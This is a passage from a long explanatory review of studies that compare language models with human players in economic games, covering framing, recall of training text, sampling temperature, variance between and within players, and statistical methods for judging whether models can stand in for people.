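| English, no role | 19.00 | 15.51 |
| Rational player | 19.00 | 15.26 |
| Human player | 19.00 | 15.27 |
| German | 19.01 | 18.09 |
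| Spanish | 19.15 | 15.11 |
| Chinese | 19.99 | 17.51 |

The roles did not change GPT-4's answers, but in Chinese it asked for 20 nearly every time. A researcher would have classed it as a level-1 player in English and a level-0 player in Chinese. GPT-3.5's answers differed by up to three shekels between languages. When the prompt told it to play as a human, its answers became less varied and their distance from the students' answers rose from 0.42 to 0.53.

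The translations changed more than the language. The German prompt, for example, ended by asking how much money the player wanted, rather than how much they would request. People might also answer differently in different languages, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The English instructions are themselves a translation of the forms the Tel Aviv students filled in.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same prompts in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet asked for 19 nearly every time, although it had asked for 20 nearly every time in the spring. Gao and colleagues describe the changes over time as small, which is true for most of the models and prompts. In this case, however, the divergence between the model's two sets of answers was 0.60, larger than the divergence between its answers and people's.

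### What the models could recite

Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the guessing game. Gao and colleagues suspected that the models knew that game from their training text, so they asked each model 100 times to state the instructions of each game. The models stated the guessing game's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time. Only Claude 3 Sonnet could reproduce the instructions of the 11–20 game, and it did so 2.9% of the time.

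We would expect this pattern if earlier successes came from memory, but the comparison covers only two games, and they differ in other ways. A player who keeps reasoning in the guessing game reaches zero and can stop there, while in the 11–20 game the same process leads back to earlier choices. A model could also have learned something from an article about the 11–20 game without being able to recite the rules on request. The test measures how familiar a game is but doesn't show whether familiarity caused the answers.

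The models' explanations suggest a simpler problem, since some models could not correctly state the consequences of a two-sentence rule. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrongly said that 16 or 12 was the request with the highest possible payoff, and both Claude models sometimes wrongly said that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. Claude 3 Opus also justified 20 as fair to the other player. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

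Gao and colleagues tried several remedies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving three sample answers. When given examples, the models mostly copied the numbers in them. The researchers got answers statistically indistinguishable from the students' only when they trained GPT-4o on all 108 choices, together with reasons reconstructed from the original article. Its divergence fell from 0.50 to 0.01. This is only a partial exception, because they tested the model on the same game and against the same 108 choices it had learned from. GPT-4o can reproduce a human distribution once it has seen it, but this is a form of recall.

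### Framing against the structure of the game

The 11–20 experiments changed a few words of the prompt. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) varied the whole story around a game and compared its effect with that of the payoffs. The study combined four games with five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, a negotiation over environmental commitments, a talk between teammates competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played every combination 300 times.

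In all four games, two players each cooperate or defect, once. The games differ only in the best reply to each move.

| Game | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | What GPT-4 mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Defected |
| Snowdrift | Defect | Cooperate | Defected |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperated |
| Prisoner's delight | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperated |

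A player who understood the payoffs would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperate in the prisoner's delight, and could reasonably do either in snowdrift and stag hunt. GPT-4 got the first two right. But it treated snowdrift like the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt like the prisoner's delight, as if it had considered only the best reply to a cooperator.

GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs than on the setting, except when the other player was a friend. It then cooperated in nearly every session of every game, even though the prompt specified a single meeting and instructed it to maximise its own gain. One of its explanations gave the single meeting as a reason to cooperate, because there would be no later chance to repair the friendship.

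GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting than on the game. It mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting lowers a player's payoff whatever the other player does. Llama 2's choices depended on both, and in three of the five settings it cooperated at a different rate in each game.

GPT-4 also often called the other games prisoner's dilemmas when the researchers asked for its reasons. Lorè and Heydari suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may be so common in the training text that the model mislabels other games as one. This is some of the most direct evidence of recall interfering with play, although the researchers picked out examples of reasoning and did not count how often it happened. The wrong label did not always lead to the wrong choice, since GPT-4 still cooperated in the stag hunt.

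Sensitivity to framing doesn't by itself make a model unlike people. Lorè and Heydari point out that people also choose differently depending on whether experimenters present the same game as a Wall Street venture or a community effort. Their experiment had no human subjects, so it can't establish whether GPT-4 reacts more strongly than people do to a friendship framing. To show that framing separates models from people, researchers would have to show that it changes the models' choices by a different amount or in a different direction.

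Two later experiments suggest that models react too little to some things that matter to people. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gave six models the same instructions and payoffs that people had received in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models used some of the same rules of thumb as people, but more rigidly and with less regard to context. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, models played dilemmas either with changing partners or with fixed neighbours in a network. Fixed neighbours can help people keep cooperating, because the same players will meet again. The models behaved much the same in both conditions, and often fell into a two-step cycle that depended little on what the others did.

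GPT-4's play in the 11–20 game fits both complaints. It changed its request when the language changed, though language doesn't affect the payoffs, and it made the same request when the payoffs changed.

### Games in disguise

Researchers can test for recall more directly by removing the details that identify a well-known game. If a model was relying on memory, it should then play worse.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, does perfectly on textbook games but much worse on games made from tables of random numbers. In these games, whatever one player wins the other loses, and the model had to state how often each player should choose each option.

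The researchers scored the answers by exploitability, which measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply, divided by twice the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, the second player could gain 2 by switching to tails, and the first could gain nothing. The highest and lowest payoffs also differ by 2, so exploitability is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. If both choose heads half the time, neither can gain by switching, so exploitability is zero.

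A game counted as solved if the best of four answers had an exploitability below 0.10. Qwen solved 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A crude rule that always picks the option with the best worst-case outcome solved 72%, 74% and 28%. Showing Qwen three solved examples reduced the share of the smallest games it solved to 10%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was recalling answers to the named games rather than working them out. The results are consistent with that, but the task also changed when the names were removed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the model needs only to name one of two options. In the random games, it usually had to calculate exact probabilities for both players and write them in a strict format, which is hard whether or not the game is familiar. A fairer test would give the same payoffs with and without the familiar name.

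The study also shows that a model of this size can learn to do more than recall. After the researchers trained the model on solved games with two and three options, it solved 61% of games with five options, a size not included in its training. Nie and colleagues stress that their study is narrow and does not support conclusions about all models or all strategic play.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) comes closer to changing only how a game is presented. The researchers rewrote the descriptions and moves of tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, without changing the underlying games. Each model played 100 games per version. Performance stayed largely the same, and the drops that did occur followed no consistent pattern across models.

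This is weak evidence that the models were reasoning, because their written reasoning often named the original game. They often recognised the milder disguises from the rules alone, but recognised two harder ones, including a version told as a story, much less often. A model that recognises tic-tac-toe can draw on what it has read about the game. A disguise is therefore a good test only if researchers also check whether the model recognised the game, and even then a model may recognise it without saying so. The models also lost some games that they surely knew from training, so having read about a game does not guarantee playing it well.

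Other findings held when the wording changed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) recast abstract repeated games as decisions by a chief executive, and its main results stayed the same. For example, models still judged their opponents less accurately when the judgement took more steps of reasoning. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 stayed unforgiving through most of their rewordings, and Mei and colleagues found that it kept giving away $50 in the dictator game. Wording can have a large effect in one game and none in another, even for the same model.

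### Retrieval as a general explanation

Researchers use recall to explain both why models sometimes resemble people and why they don't. Gao and colleagues attribute the resemblance to models remembering how people played a game, which lets them repeat those choices. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that models differ from people because they retrieve the textbook solution to a famous game, while people have to work out their choices with limited memory, time and attention.

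Teo writes the difference as two equations:

human choice = strategic choice + δ

model choice = strategic choice

The strategic choice is the one standard theory recommends, usually an equilibrium, and δ is the gap between that choice and what a person does. In the dictator game, theory recommends giving nothing and people give 28% on average, so δ is 28 percentage points. Any departure from theory gives a nonzero δ by definition. Teo further claims that δ varies in regular ways that reflect human limits, and that it is close to zero for models in famous games. In a game missing from its training text, a model would have to compute its choice, and would then make errors that look different from people's.

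He proposes four tests of whether a set of departures from theory has the human form.

| Test | What researchers would measure | What Teo expects |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on conditions | Whether δ varies with the type of game, the stakes, the framing and how identifiable the opponent is | A statistically significant relationship in people |
| Asymmetry | Whether δ leans to one side, as it would if people minded losses more than they valued gains | Skewness above 0.5 in the predicted direction in people |
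| Dependence on the past | Whether a player's last choice helps to predict the next one, after allowing for the state of the game | Yes for people, no for models |
| Rewording | Whether δ stays stable over at least five versions of the instructions with the same meaning | Variation below 20% of the average for people, more for models |

A model would refute the explanation if it showed human-like departures in a famous game without a prompt inviting it to behave like a person, or if it showed human-like departures in a new game. Teo wants researchers to search large public collections of training text for the new game before they test it, so that no one can explain away an awkward result afterwards.

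Teo has not yet collected data for this proposal, but published results already count against the second equation. The solution to the prisoner's dilemma must be among the most common in any training text, yet GPT-4 usually cooperated in the first round, and several Claude models often did so even in the last. In the dictator game, GPT-4's δ was 50 points, larger than people's. In Teo's own summary of the literature, models share more fairly and cooperate more than people, which places them further from the selfish solution.

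The models may well have retrieved something else, such as the widespread approval of equal splits, but anyone who argues this can no longer claim that the models play the textbook solution. Teo also allows the strategic choice to come from any of several theories, including level-k reasoning. Unless researchers choose the theory in advance, they could count almost any answer as strategic.

The explanation fits some reasoning models better. GPT-5.4 apparently named zero every time in the guessing game, and DeepSeek-R1 almost never gave anything as the dictator. But an equilibrium answer from a reasoning model could come from calculation as easily as from memory. Teo accepts that these models compute, and argues that they are limited by how much computing they are allowed to do rather than by human constraints such as working memory.

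Earlier experiments also give mixed results on his tests. Paraphrasing the guessing game changed GPT-4o mini's guesses a good deal, as he would expect, but rewording the dictator game did not change how much GPT-4 gave. In the bomb risk game, GPT-3.5 became more cautious after an explosion, as people did. No textbook solution includes this dependence on the past. Nobody has yet run all four tests on people and models together.

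*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's models have recognisably different styles of play, which would be unexpected if they mainly retrieved the same published material. In tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gemini adapted to its circumstances, while OpenAI's models cooperated even when this lost them points. The study concludes that the models reason, because they were presumably trained on the same literature and because no model can memorise the right reply to an unfamiliar, partly random opponent.

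The second argument is stronger than the first. Different styles could result from differences in later training, without either model reasoning about the game. But a model that changes its play as it observes an opponent is using information that was not in its training text. In rock-paper-scissors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 also found patterns in the moves of particular programs. Recall therefore can't fully explain play in repeated games. It remains a serious possibility for single decisions in famous games, which provide most of the comparisons with people.

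### New games with new human data

Gao and colleagues tested models from early 2024 or before, which companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. A later experiment with GPT-4o gave a similar result. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) ran the 11–20 game 1,000 times with no persona prompt, and GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of the runs. It also overwhelmingly chose 19 in the cycle and costless versions. But GPT-4o is also a 2024 model and has no built-in reasoning, so neither study shows how the leading models of late 2026 play.

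Repeating the 11–20 game experiment on newer models would no longer settle the question, because those models may have been trained on the published results. Gao and colleagues warned that their findings could change as soon as a model memorised the original article or their own. If a new model chose 17 about a third of the time, as the students did, it might be reasoning like them or recalling the published results.

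Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing games and having new human subjects play them. A model can't have read the results of an experiment that took place after its training ended. The game also has to be new, or a model could infer the human results from similar published ones.

Manning and Horton did this on a large scale. They created 883,320 games by combining variations on the 11–20 game, changing the range of numbers, the size and conditions of the bonus, the way the money is divided and other features. Some games rewarded cooperation, in others one player's gain was the other's loss, and many had an option that was best whatever the other player did. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. Because the draw was random, the average accuracy of predictions in these games is a fair estimate of their average accuracy in all 883,320.

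Plain GPT-4o did not predict people well. Manning and Horton compared it with a version that used persona prompts they had prepared. In the average game, the prompted version gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. Plain GPT-4o therefore seems to have been a slightly worse guide to human play than the Nash equilibrium, which people are known to violate. This supports the sceptics' warning about carrying results over from famous games, at least for GPT-4o.

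Reasoning models look better on a different set of new games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), people and language models judged the likely payoffs in 121 unfamiliar games. OpenAI's o1 came closer than models without built-in reasoning to both people's judgements and the correct values, though it was still some way off the correct values. Since nobody had published answers for these games, o1 must have worked out at least part of its answers. But the participants were judging the games rather than playing them for money, and a model that evaluates a new game as people do may still choose differently when it plays.

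## What repeated answers from one model can be compared with

All four readings compare many answers from one model with single answers from many people. People's answers vary partly because the people themselves differ, while a model's answers to the same prompt vary because the software picks its words partly at random. Two charts of answers can therefore look alike even though the variation in them means different things.

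### Where a model's randomness comes from

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, then draws the next token according to those probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score of i ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score of j ÷ T) over all tokens j

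Suppose a model playing the dictator in the dictator game chooses between two tokens, "50" and "0", and scores "50" two points higher. At a sampling temperature of 1, it gives $50 in 88% of sessions. At 0.5 it does so in 98%, and at 2 in 73%. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the percentage depends on both the model and the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, which makes it the most natural choice for a comparison with people.

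In games where good play is random, temperature strongly affects how a model plays. A model that chooses one option 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 will choose it 97% of the time at 0.25. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested this in matching pennies, where one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one task, the prompt specified how often to choose each option. The open model Qwen3.8 missed the stated probabilities by an average of 17.6 percentage points at a temperature of 0.25 and 9.1 points at 1. Raising the temperature helped Nemotron much less. At every temperature, it chose the option it was supposed to choose less often in about 37% of replies, because it favoured whichever option the prompt gave the probability for, even when that probability was low.

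When a model writes out its reasoning first, chance affects every token of the reasoning, and an early word can determine the final number. This makes the effect of temperature on the answer hard to predict from the formula, so researchers have to measure it. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) measured it in eight games. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the score rose from 15.3 to 41.2 in the public goods game and from 48.0 to 65.4 in the two-thirds guessing game, but hardly changed in a game about dividing a dollar. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), changing the temperature had little effect on estimates of the models' level-k reasoning.

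At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token each time. This discards information, since a model that leans 51 to 49 towards $50 and one that leans 99 to 1 will both give $50 in every session. Sessions also often differ, even though always taking the highest-scoring token should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

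The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting the enormous number gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text then changes too. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

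Variation between repeated answers at a temperature of 0 comes from rounding and other users' traffic, so it isn't a sign of hesitation. It will seldom change a one-word answer when one answer is much more likely than the others, though it might change a long chain of reasoning.

With many recent models, researchers can't set the temperature. Microsoft lists it among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support on its cloud service. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, includes a table compiled by users in which GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is switched off. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes controls for how much the model reasons and how long its answers are. Developers probably restrict temperature because they train these models to reason at one setting and can't vouch for the results at others.

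OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends. A researcher who requested 0 without checking could publish a setting that had no effect. Studies that vary the temperature are now mostly limited to open models answering without reasoning, as *Do Language Models Mix?* was.

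### People's errors and what they cost

People are not perfectly consistent either, and economists have a standard way to describe their inconsistency. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the best reply of standard theory with a quantal response, in which better options are more likely but never certain. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give the most common version for two options:

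probability of option 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × (payoff of option 1 − payoff of option 2)))

The parameter λ measures precision. When λ is 0, a player choosing between two options picks each half the time, and as λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the better one. With λ at 0.2, a player takes an option worth $10 more 88% of the time, but an option worth $1 more only 55% of the time, so mistakes are rarer when they cost more. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also take one another's mistakes into account.

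For two tokens, the softmax is the same formula, with 1 ÷ T replacing λ and token scores replacing payoffs. The scores reflect everything the model has learned about which text is likely to come next, including, perhaps, that $50 is a popular answer. Payoffs affect the choice only through their effect on the scores. If two mistakes have equally low scores, raising the temperature makes both equally more likely, even if one costs a dollar and the other a thousand.

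A model's choices can still follow a quantal response curve. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model saw the colour of a ball and had to infer which of two boxes it came from. The model chose a box more often when the evidence for it was stronger, roughly as the formula predicts. Its choices became more random at higher temperatures. Presumably the model's scores for the boxes tracked the evidence in this task, but they may not do so in a game where the model has a strong habit, such as splitting money equally.

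A model's λ is hard to compare with people's. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that a λ fitted to a model's choices mixes the model's preferences with the temperature. Separating them requires the token probabilities, which Microsoft lists as unavailable for reasoning models. λ also depends on the payoff units, so the same behaviour gives a λ one hundredth as large when payoffs are stated in cents instead of dollars.

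In matching pennies, *Do Language Models Mix?* found that a tenfold increase in the prize moved a model's average choice by at most 4.4 percentage points. The game's equilibrium doesn't depend on the size of the prize, and people hardly react to it in similar games either, so the average result doesn't show that models respond to stakes differently from people.

In one version of the game, Gemma 4 chose "Left" in 20.8% of replies when the prize was $10, 39.8% when it was $100 and 24.8% when it was $1,000. The share for Luna, a reasoning model, also peaked at $100. A sensible response to incentives would not rise and then fall like this, and the study concludes that changing the prize affected the models the way a change of wording would.

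### One choice from many people, many choices from one model

Most people in these data decide once, while a model makes the same decision many times. To see why this matters, suppose that half of all people always give $0 as dictators and the other half always give $50, so the average gift is $25. A model that always gives $25 matches this average, but its gifts never vary, and no person plays that way. A model that chooses between $0 and $50 at random in each session matches the whole distribution, but it repeats its previous answer only half the time, whereas each person always repeats theirs.

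Statisticians separate the two kinds of spread with the law of total variance. If Y is the gift and i is the player who makes it, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | i)] + Var(E[Y | i])

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is within-subject variation, which is how much one player's gifts vary on average. The second is between-subject variation, which is how much players' averages differ. In the example, each gift is $25 away from the average, so the total variance is 25², or 625. All of it is between-subject variation for the people and within-subject variation for the random model, which is a single subject.

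An experiment that tests each person once measures only the left side of the equation. It can't distinguish a population in which some people always give and the rest always keep from one in which everyone chooses at random. The MobLab figures for the dictator game come from this kind of experiment, so a perfect match with them wouldn't show whether a model had reproduced how individuals behave.

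A researcher who wants to know how a crowd will divide money once could use the random model, but it would mislead in a repeated game. Someone who receives $50 from one of these people can count on $50 next time, but a recipient can't use the random model's last gift to predict its next one. Trust and reputation could therefore develop among the people but not among copies of the model.

Real people fall somewhere between the two extremes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that measured this by asking the same people again. Park and colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 individuals from long interviews, then compared how well each simulation matched the person's answers with how well the person reproduced them two weeks later. On a general survey of attitudes, the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people. For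 example, if a person repeats 80% of their answers, a simulation scores 85% by matching 68% of them. Without the second set of answers, the whole remaining 32% would have been counted as simulation error.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) also included repeated human choices, in the trust game. It compared 492 choices by 82 people, an average of six each, with 630 to 700 runs of each of three chatbots. The people's choices had twice the standard deviation of any chatbot's, but that spread includes differences between people as well as the variation within each person, which is the only kind a single chatbot can show. A fairer comparison would be with the variation of a typical individual, and the chatbot might then no longer look unusually consistent.

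*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) argues that researchers haven't settled what a model should represent. They may treat it as one typical person, as Mei and colleagues did, treat each session as a random draw from the whole population, or treat the model as a store of many characters that suitable persona prompts can bring out. The random-draw view fits the existing data worst, because model answers vary much less than people's and usually cluster around one value, while human answers often cluster around several, which suggests distinct groups of people.

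### Six forecasters over fifty rounds

Long experiments let researchers study each player separately, because every player makes many decisions. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) uses one that Heemeijer and colleagues ran with people in 2009. Six players forecast the price of a good for 50 rounds and earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price. Their forecasts also determine that price, so the experiment is in effect a repeated guessing game.

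Apart from a little random noise, the price follows one of two rules:

positive feedback: price = (20 ÷ 21) × (average forecast + 3)

negative feedback: price = (20 ÷ 21) × (123 − average forecast)

In both markets, if everyone forecasts the equilibrium price of 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 80, the price under positive feedback is 79, so the mistaken forecast almost comes true, as in a speculative boom. Under negative feedback the price is 41, as when farmers expect high prices, plant too much and drive the price down.

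In March and April 2024, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the markets with six copies of GPT-3.5 or six copies of GPT-4. They tried temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Each copy saw the past prices, its own past forecasts, and its own reasoning from the last one, three or five rounds. With three rounds of reasoning and a temperature of 1, the markets roughly resembled the human ones. Under negative feedback, people reached the equilibrium within about 10 rounds, GPT-4 within 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 after about 25. Under positive feedback, prices swung widely in the human and GPT-3.5 markets but soon settled slightly above 60 in the GPT-4 markets. Memory mattered more than temperature, and GPT-4's markets never settled when each copy saw only one round of its reasoning.

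The researchers then fitted a simple forecasting rule to each player. The rule combined the last price, the player's own last forecast, the equilibrium price and the latest change in price. The weight on the latest change measures how strongly a player follows trends. For people, this weight averaged 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. GPT-4's averages were close to these, while GPT-3.5's was higher than people's under positive feedback.

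The players' individual rules differed more, with people's much more widely scattered than the models'. Under positive feedback, people fell into two groups. One started from the last price and added the trend, and the other gradually adjusted its earlier forecasts. The models had no distinct group of the first kind. Comparing only average trend-following would have made GPT-4 look like a good substitute for the human players.

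The six copies began with the same instructions, so at first only chance could make them differ. In one GPT-3.5 market, prices had been climbing for many rounds when one copy cut its forecast by 2.5 and stopped the rise. In its written reasoning, the copy still predicted that the price would go up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to noise from the high temperature. A human bubble can burst because some traders come to doubt that prices will keep rising, but this one seems to have ended because of a random draw, while every copy still expected prices to rise.

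*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that model traders in simulated asset markets ended with more similar portfolios than people did. Prices stayed close to the asset's fundamental value, whereas human traders typically produce bubbles in such markets. Both studies used models that are now old, but as Xie and colleagues' results showed, newer versions don't necessarily give more varied answers.

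### What a larger sample buys

Extra sessions cost little, and researchers have run from 30 to 1,000 per condition. If a model cooperates in 90% of 30 sessions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30), or about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 sessions, it is about 2 points. Even 30 identical answers don't show that a model always answers the same way, because a model that gave a different answer 9% of the time would still produce 30 identical answers about once in 17 attempts.

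These margins apply to one version of one model, with one prompt and one set of settings. They show how much the result might change if the researcher repeated the same sessions. Most claims in this field are broader, and running more sessions with the same setup doesn't show that the result holds beyond it.

Pseudo-replication is the error of treating repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from separate subjects. In the trust-game study, 82 people made six choices each, for a total of 492. These are equivalent to 492 ÷ (1 + 5ρ) independent choices, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between people. If everyone always repeats their own choice, ρ is 1 and the 492 choices are equivalent to only 82 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 141.

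The same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose a model cooperates 70% of the time on average across all reasonable wordings of a game, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who runs one wording 1,000 times will report a margin of error of about 3 points. But that wording might be unusual, so the margin is about 20 points if the result is used to estimate how the model plays the game in general. Running 20 wordings 50 times each takes the same number of sessions and reduces that margin to about 5 points.

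A standard deviation of 10 points is plausible, given how much a paraphrase changed GPT-4o mini's guesses in the guessing game. Some researchers now vary the prompt deliberately. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated four of Mei and colleagues' games with four models, collected 100 valid answers per scenario, and varied the persona and the form of the answer.

A claim about language models in general also needs a sample of models. Five models from one company share much of their training, so they provide less evidence for such a claim than five unrelated models would. A claim about a single dated version avoids this problem, but it may be of little use once the company withdraws that version.

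### What each measure can hide

Even with a good sample, how closely a model appears to match people depends on the measure researchers use. The table compares four imaginary models with the earlier population, in which half of people always give $0 and half always give $50. Jensen–Shannon divergence is on a scale from 0 to 0.69, as in Gao and colleagues' study, and Wasserstein distance is in dollars.

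| Model | Difference in means | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance | Repeats its last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives $25 | $0 | 0.69 | $25 | 100% |
| Gives $0 or $50 at random | $0 | 0 | $0 | 50% |
| Always gives $50 | $25 | 0.22 | $25 | 100% |
| Gives $1 or $49 at random | $0 | 0.69 | $1 | 50% |

The difference in means doesn't distinguish three of these models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is as bad for the model that gives $1 or $49 as for the one that always gives $25, because it counts only exact matches, not near misses. The Wasserstein distance accounts for near misses but is the same for a model that always plays like half the population and a model that plays like nobody. All three measures compare total distributions, so only the last column shows that the random model is unlike any individual.

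The Jensen–Shannon divergence also exaggerates differences in small samples. If two groups of 50 people from the same population chose among ten options, their answers would differ by roughly 0.045 on average by chance. A model's score is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the divergence between two random halves of the human sample.

Squared error, a common way to score predictions, can favour a model whose choices match no person's. If a researcher uses each model's gift to predict the gift of a randomly chosen person, the model that always gives $25 has an average squared error of 625, and the random model has 1,250. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, a model can estimate human responses as accurately, by squared error, as an estimator built from human data.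 The result is about the average response for a given question and type of person. A model could meet this standard, as it could Mei and colleagues' scoring rule, and still miss all the variety among people.

Significance tests cause a different problem, because "no significant difference" is easy to mistake for evidence of similarity. Suppose 45% of people and 60% of a model's sessions cooperate, with 30 observations each. This 15-point gap is not significant on a standard test. With 10,000 observations each, even a 2-point gap would be. Extra sessions cost almost nothing, so researchers can largely determine the result by choosing how many to run.

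In the trust-game study, the chatbots differed significantly from one another, with Claude sending 8% to 12% more than ChatGPT-4 and Bard, but they did not differ significantly from people. According to the study, the lack of a significant difference from people may reflect the human sample's smaller size and greater variability. The chatbots were therefore not necessarily closer to people than to each other.

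An equivalence test is more useful because it checks whether the difference is small enough not to matter. The researcher first states a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and then sees whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside it. Suppose the model cooperates 47% of the time and people 45%. With 1,000 observations each, the interval runs from about −1.7 to 5.7 points, so the difference isn't significant, but the data don't establish equivalence either. With 10,000 each, the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the difference is statistically significant but small enough to ignore.

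An equivalence test on averages would still pass the model that always gives $25, so researchers need a margin for each feature that matters to them. Choosing the margins also takes judgement, because a two-point difference in cooperation may be trivial to a psychologist but expensive for a company that runs millions of transactions. The test has little value if researchers choose the margins after seeing the results.

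### Checking a stand-in against people

Much recent writing on method asks how much human data researchers still need. Hullman and colleagues describe a common practice they call validate-then-simulate, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results, then use it in place of people in related experiments. For example, one group took a model's success in reproducing known patterns in trust games as a reason to use it to study human trust more widely. Hullman and colleagues object that agreement in one setting can't guarantee that the errors in the next will be small or random.

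Cui and colleagues had models repeat 156 published experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Low variety in the models' answers may explain part of this. If a model gives $50 in nearly every session under one instruction and $49 under another, the difference will be statistically significant, although ordinary variation among people would hide a one-dollar difference. Models also tended to overestimate the size of real effects, both in these experiments and in a separate collection of 70 survey experiments.

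Like Horton and his co-authors, Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploratory work. For firm conclusions, they favour statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to correct a larger number of model answers. Suppose a model predicts the gifts of 100 people who also play the game, and its predictions are $24 too high on average. If it predicts an average of $50 for 10,000 other people, the corrected estimate is $26. The correction removes the model's bias if the 100 people are representative of the rest.

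The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts differences between individual people. If it predicts $50 for everybody, its 10,000 extra predictions add nothing, and the corrected estimate is exactly as uncertain as the average of the 100 human gifts. A model that predicts $0 or $50 at random does worse, even though its answers have the same distribution as the human gifts. Because those answers are unrelated to what each person gave, using them at full weight would roughly double the variance of the estimate. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest where human behaviour is highly variable.

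### A design that could settle the question

A study that avoided these problems would have to measure people more than once. For the dictator game with $100, researchers could write 20 versions of the instructions with the same meaning. They could then recruit 400 people to play twice, two weeks apart, with a version drawn at random each time. The gap would make it harder for people to remember and repeat their first answer. Comparing each person's two choices would show how consistent individuals are, and the different versions would show how much of the inconsistency comes from wording. Real payments would matter as much as in any other experiment with people.

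The model would receive all 20 wordings, with 50 fresh sessions for each. The researchers would record the model's exact version and settings, and treat any other model as a separate subject. They could then measure how much the model's answers vary because of wording and how much they vary when the wording is fixed, and compare each amount with that of a typical person. If wording changed people's answers as much as the model's, sensitivity to wording would no longer count as a difference between them.

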